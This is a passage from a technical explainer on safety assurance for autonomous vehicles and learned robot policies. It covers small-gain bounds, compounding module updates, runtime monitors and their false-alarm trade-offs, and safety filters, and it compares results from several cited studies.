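The product of the gains is below 1 in every row, yet this car leaves its lane and keeps going. None of the calculated limits is valid, because each lies beyond the offsets the team tested. Engineers who used the log and checked only the product would conclude that the car stays within half a metre. As with Dean and colleagues' bound, they also need to check that the limit falls inside the tested range. The limit is inside that range with the recorded driver's steering, since that car settles at 0.2 metres.

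A gain also describes the worst case, which a sample of images may not include. Perception error depends on speed, weather and sometimes earlier images as well as on the offset.

Prediction is harder still, because one of the gains is other drivers' reaction to the planner. As with pedestrians near a robot, engineers can only estimate that gain from observed behaviour, which would support a probabilistic claim but not a strict bound.

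However, the small-gain condition can reject safe cars. It uses only the size of each error, so it treats an error that steers the car back to the centre like one that steers it outwards.

### Several small updates

Suppose a loop passes through perception, prediction, planning and control, each with a gain of 0.9, so the product of the gains is 0.66. Each of the four teams then releases an update that raises its module's gain by 20%, to 1.08. A team that tests its own update with the other three old modules finds a product of 0.79, and the update passes. With all four updates installed, the product is 1.36.

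A fixed gain limit of 0.95 per module would prevent this, because the gains of four modules at the limit multiply to 0.81, and each of the updates would exceed the limit. Each team would have to remeasure its module's gain after every retraining, since retraining can change a learned module's errors even on the same data.

Somebody also has to choose the limits. A limit of 0.95 for perception makes sense only for a particular loop, safety requirement and set of road conditions, and the perception team cannot learn any of these by studying its detector. Saoud and colleagues explicitly leave open how to derive the component contracts from the system's requirement. Leveson's argument therefore still applies to writing the contracts, even though each team can check its own contract separately.

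Standards and regulations also address the whole vehicle. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example because perception is not good enough for the situation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying how an updated system depends on others. To cover closed-loop shift, that process would have to include dependencies that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as a new planner's effect on the camera's images.

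### Checking assumptions while driving

If engineers cannot be sure that an assumption will always hold, the vehicle can check it during operation. A *runtime monitor* is software that does this and triggers a fallback, such as braking, when the check fails.

A monitor needs information that doesn't come from the module it checks. In the lane example, the faulty module never outputs an offset above 0.3 metres, the limit of accurate perception, so an alarm set to trigger above that value would not go off as the car left its lane. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, some monitors compare a network's output with a laser scanner or a second camera, which could catch such a fault. The survey also warns against detecting unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for detecting wrong outputs, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a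 familiar one.

Missed alarms and false alarms trade off against each other. Suppose perception is wrong on 1% of frames, and a monitor catches 80% of the wrong frames but also rejects 5% of the right ones. At ten frames per second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every two seconds and misses a wrong frame about every 50 seconds. Only one alarm in seven is real. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many false ones, but the car would react later to a real error.

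Like a detector's error rate, these rates can change once the monitor runs in the loop. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* cites work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. It recommends measuring how much a monitor improves the complete system's safety and how often the monitor interrupts normal operation.

### Fallbacks that lead somewhere new

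A correct alarm is useful only if the fallback is safe. According to the same survey, handing control to a person can be dangerous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Switching to a simpler controller often doesn't help with perception faults, because the simpler controller also needs to know where things are.

Dulac and colleagues give a cautionary example from nuclear power. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

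With learned policies, the fallback can cause a closed-loop shift of its own. A *safety filter* replaces an action that it judges dangerous, which takes the robot to a state that the policy would not have chosen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compares three filters on a policy that had learned by copying 200 safe demonstrations:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Did not finish | Actions filtered |
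|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 51% | 42% | 7% | 9% |
| SafeOnly | 38% | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| UNISafe | 15% | 57% | 28% | 38% |

LatentSafe appears to make this policy fail more often (51% of runs, up from 44%), although it reduced the failures of another policy, which had learned by trial and error, from 41% to 30%. Perhaps the copying policy had no experience of the states to which the filter moved it, but the increase could easily be chance if each figure came from 100 runs. UNISafe, which accounts for uncertainty in its learned model, prevented about two-thirds of the failures, but most of these became unfinished runs instead of successes.

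A fallback that stays close to the training data can limit the shift. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that slows down or stops along the path its policy has already planned, instead of being pushed off it. Reachable sets are calculated to verify that the braking is safe. In simulation and three real tasks near people, the robot completed its task up to 68% more often than with filters that change its direction. A car could also brake along its path, but the vehicle behind it would have to react.

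A safety filter can greatly reduce collisions and still leave many. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter for robots that follow language instructions reduced the share of runs with a collision from 66% to 27%. The robots completed their tasks about as often as before, at just over 60%.

Developers can also train the policy with the filter switched on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid triggering unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the policy together. It keeps old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe states, because an improving policy visits them less often and the filter might otherwise forget them. It also lets the backup policy control some of the training runs, which gives the filter data from the states that the backup policy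 reaches.

*FAITH* includes a safety proof for an ideal filter, but notes that the proof does not cover the deployed controller, whose learned filter is only an approximation. The policy has also adapted to one filter. If another team replaces that filter with a stricter one, the policy will receive corrections that did not occur in training.
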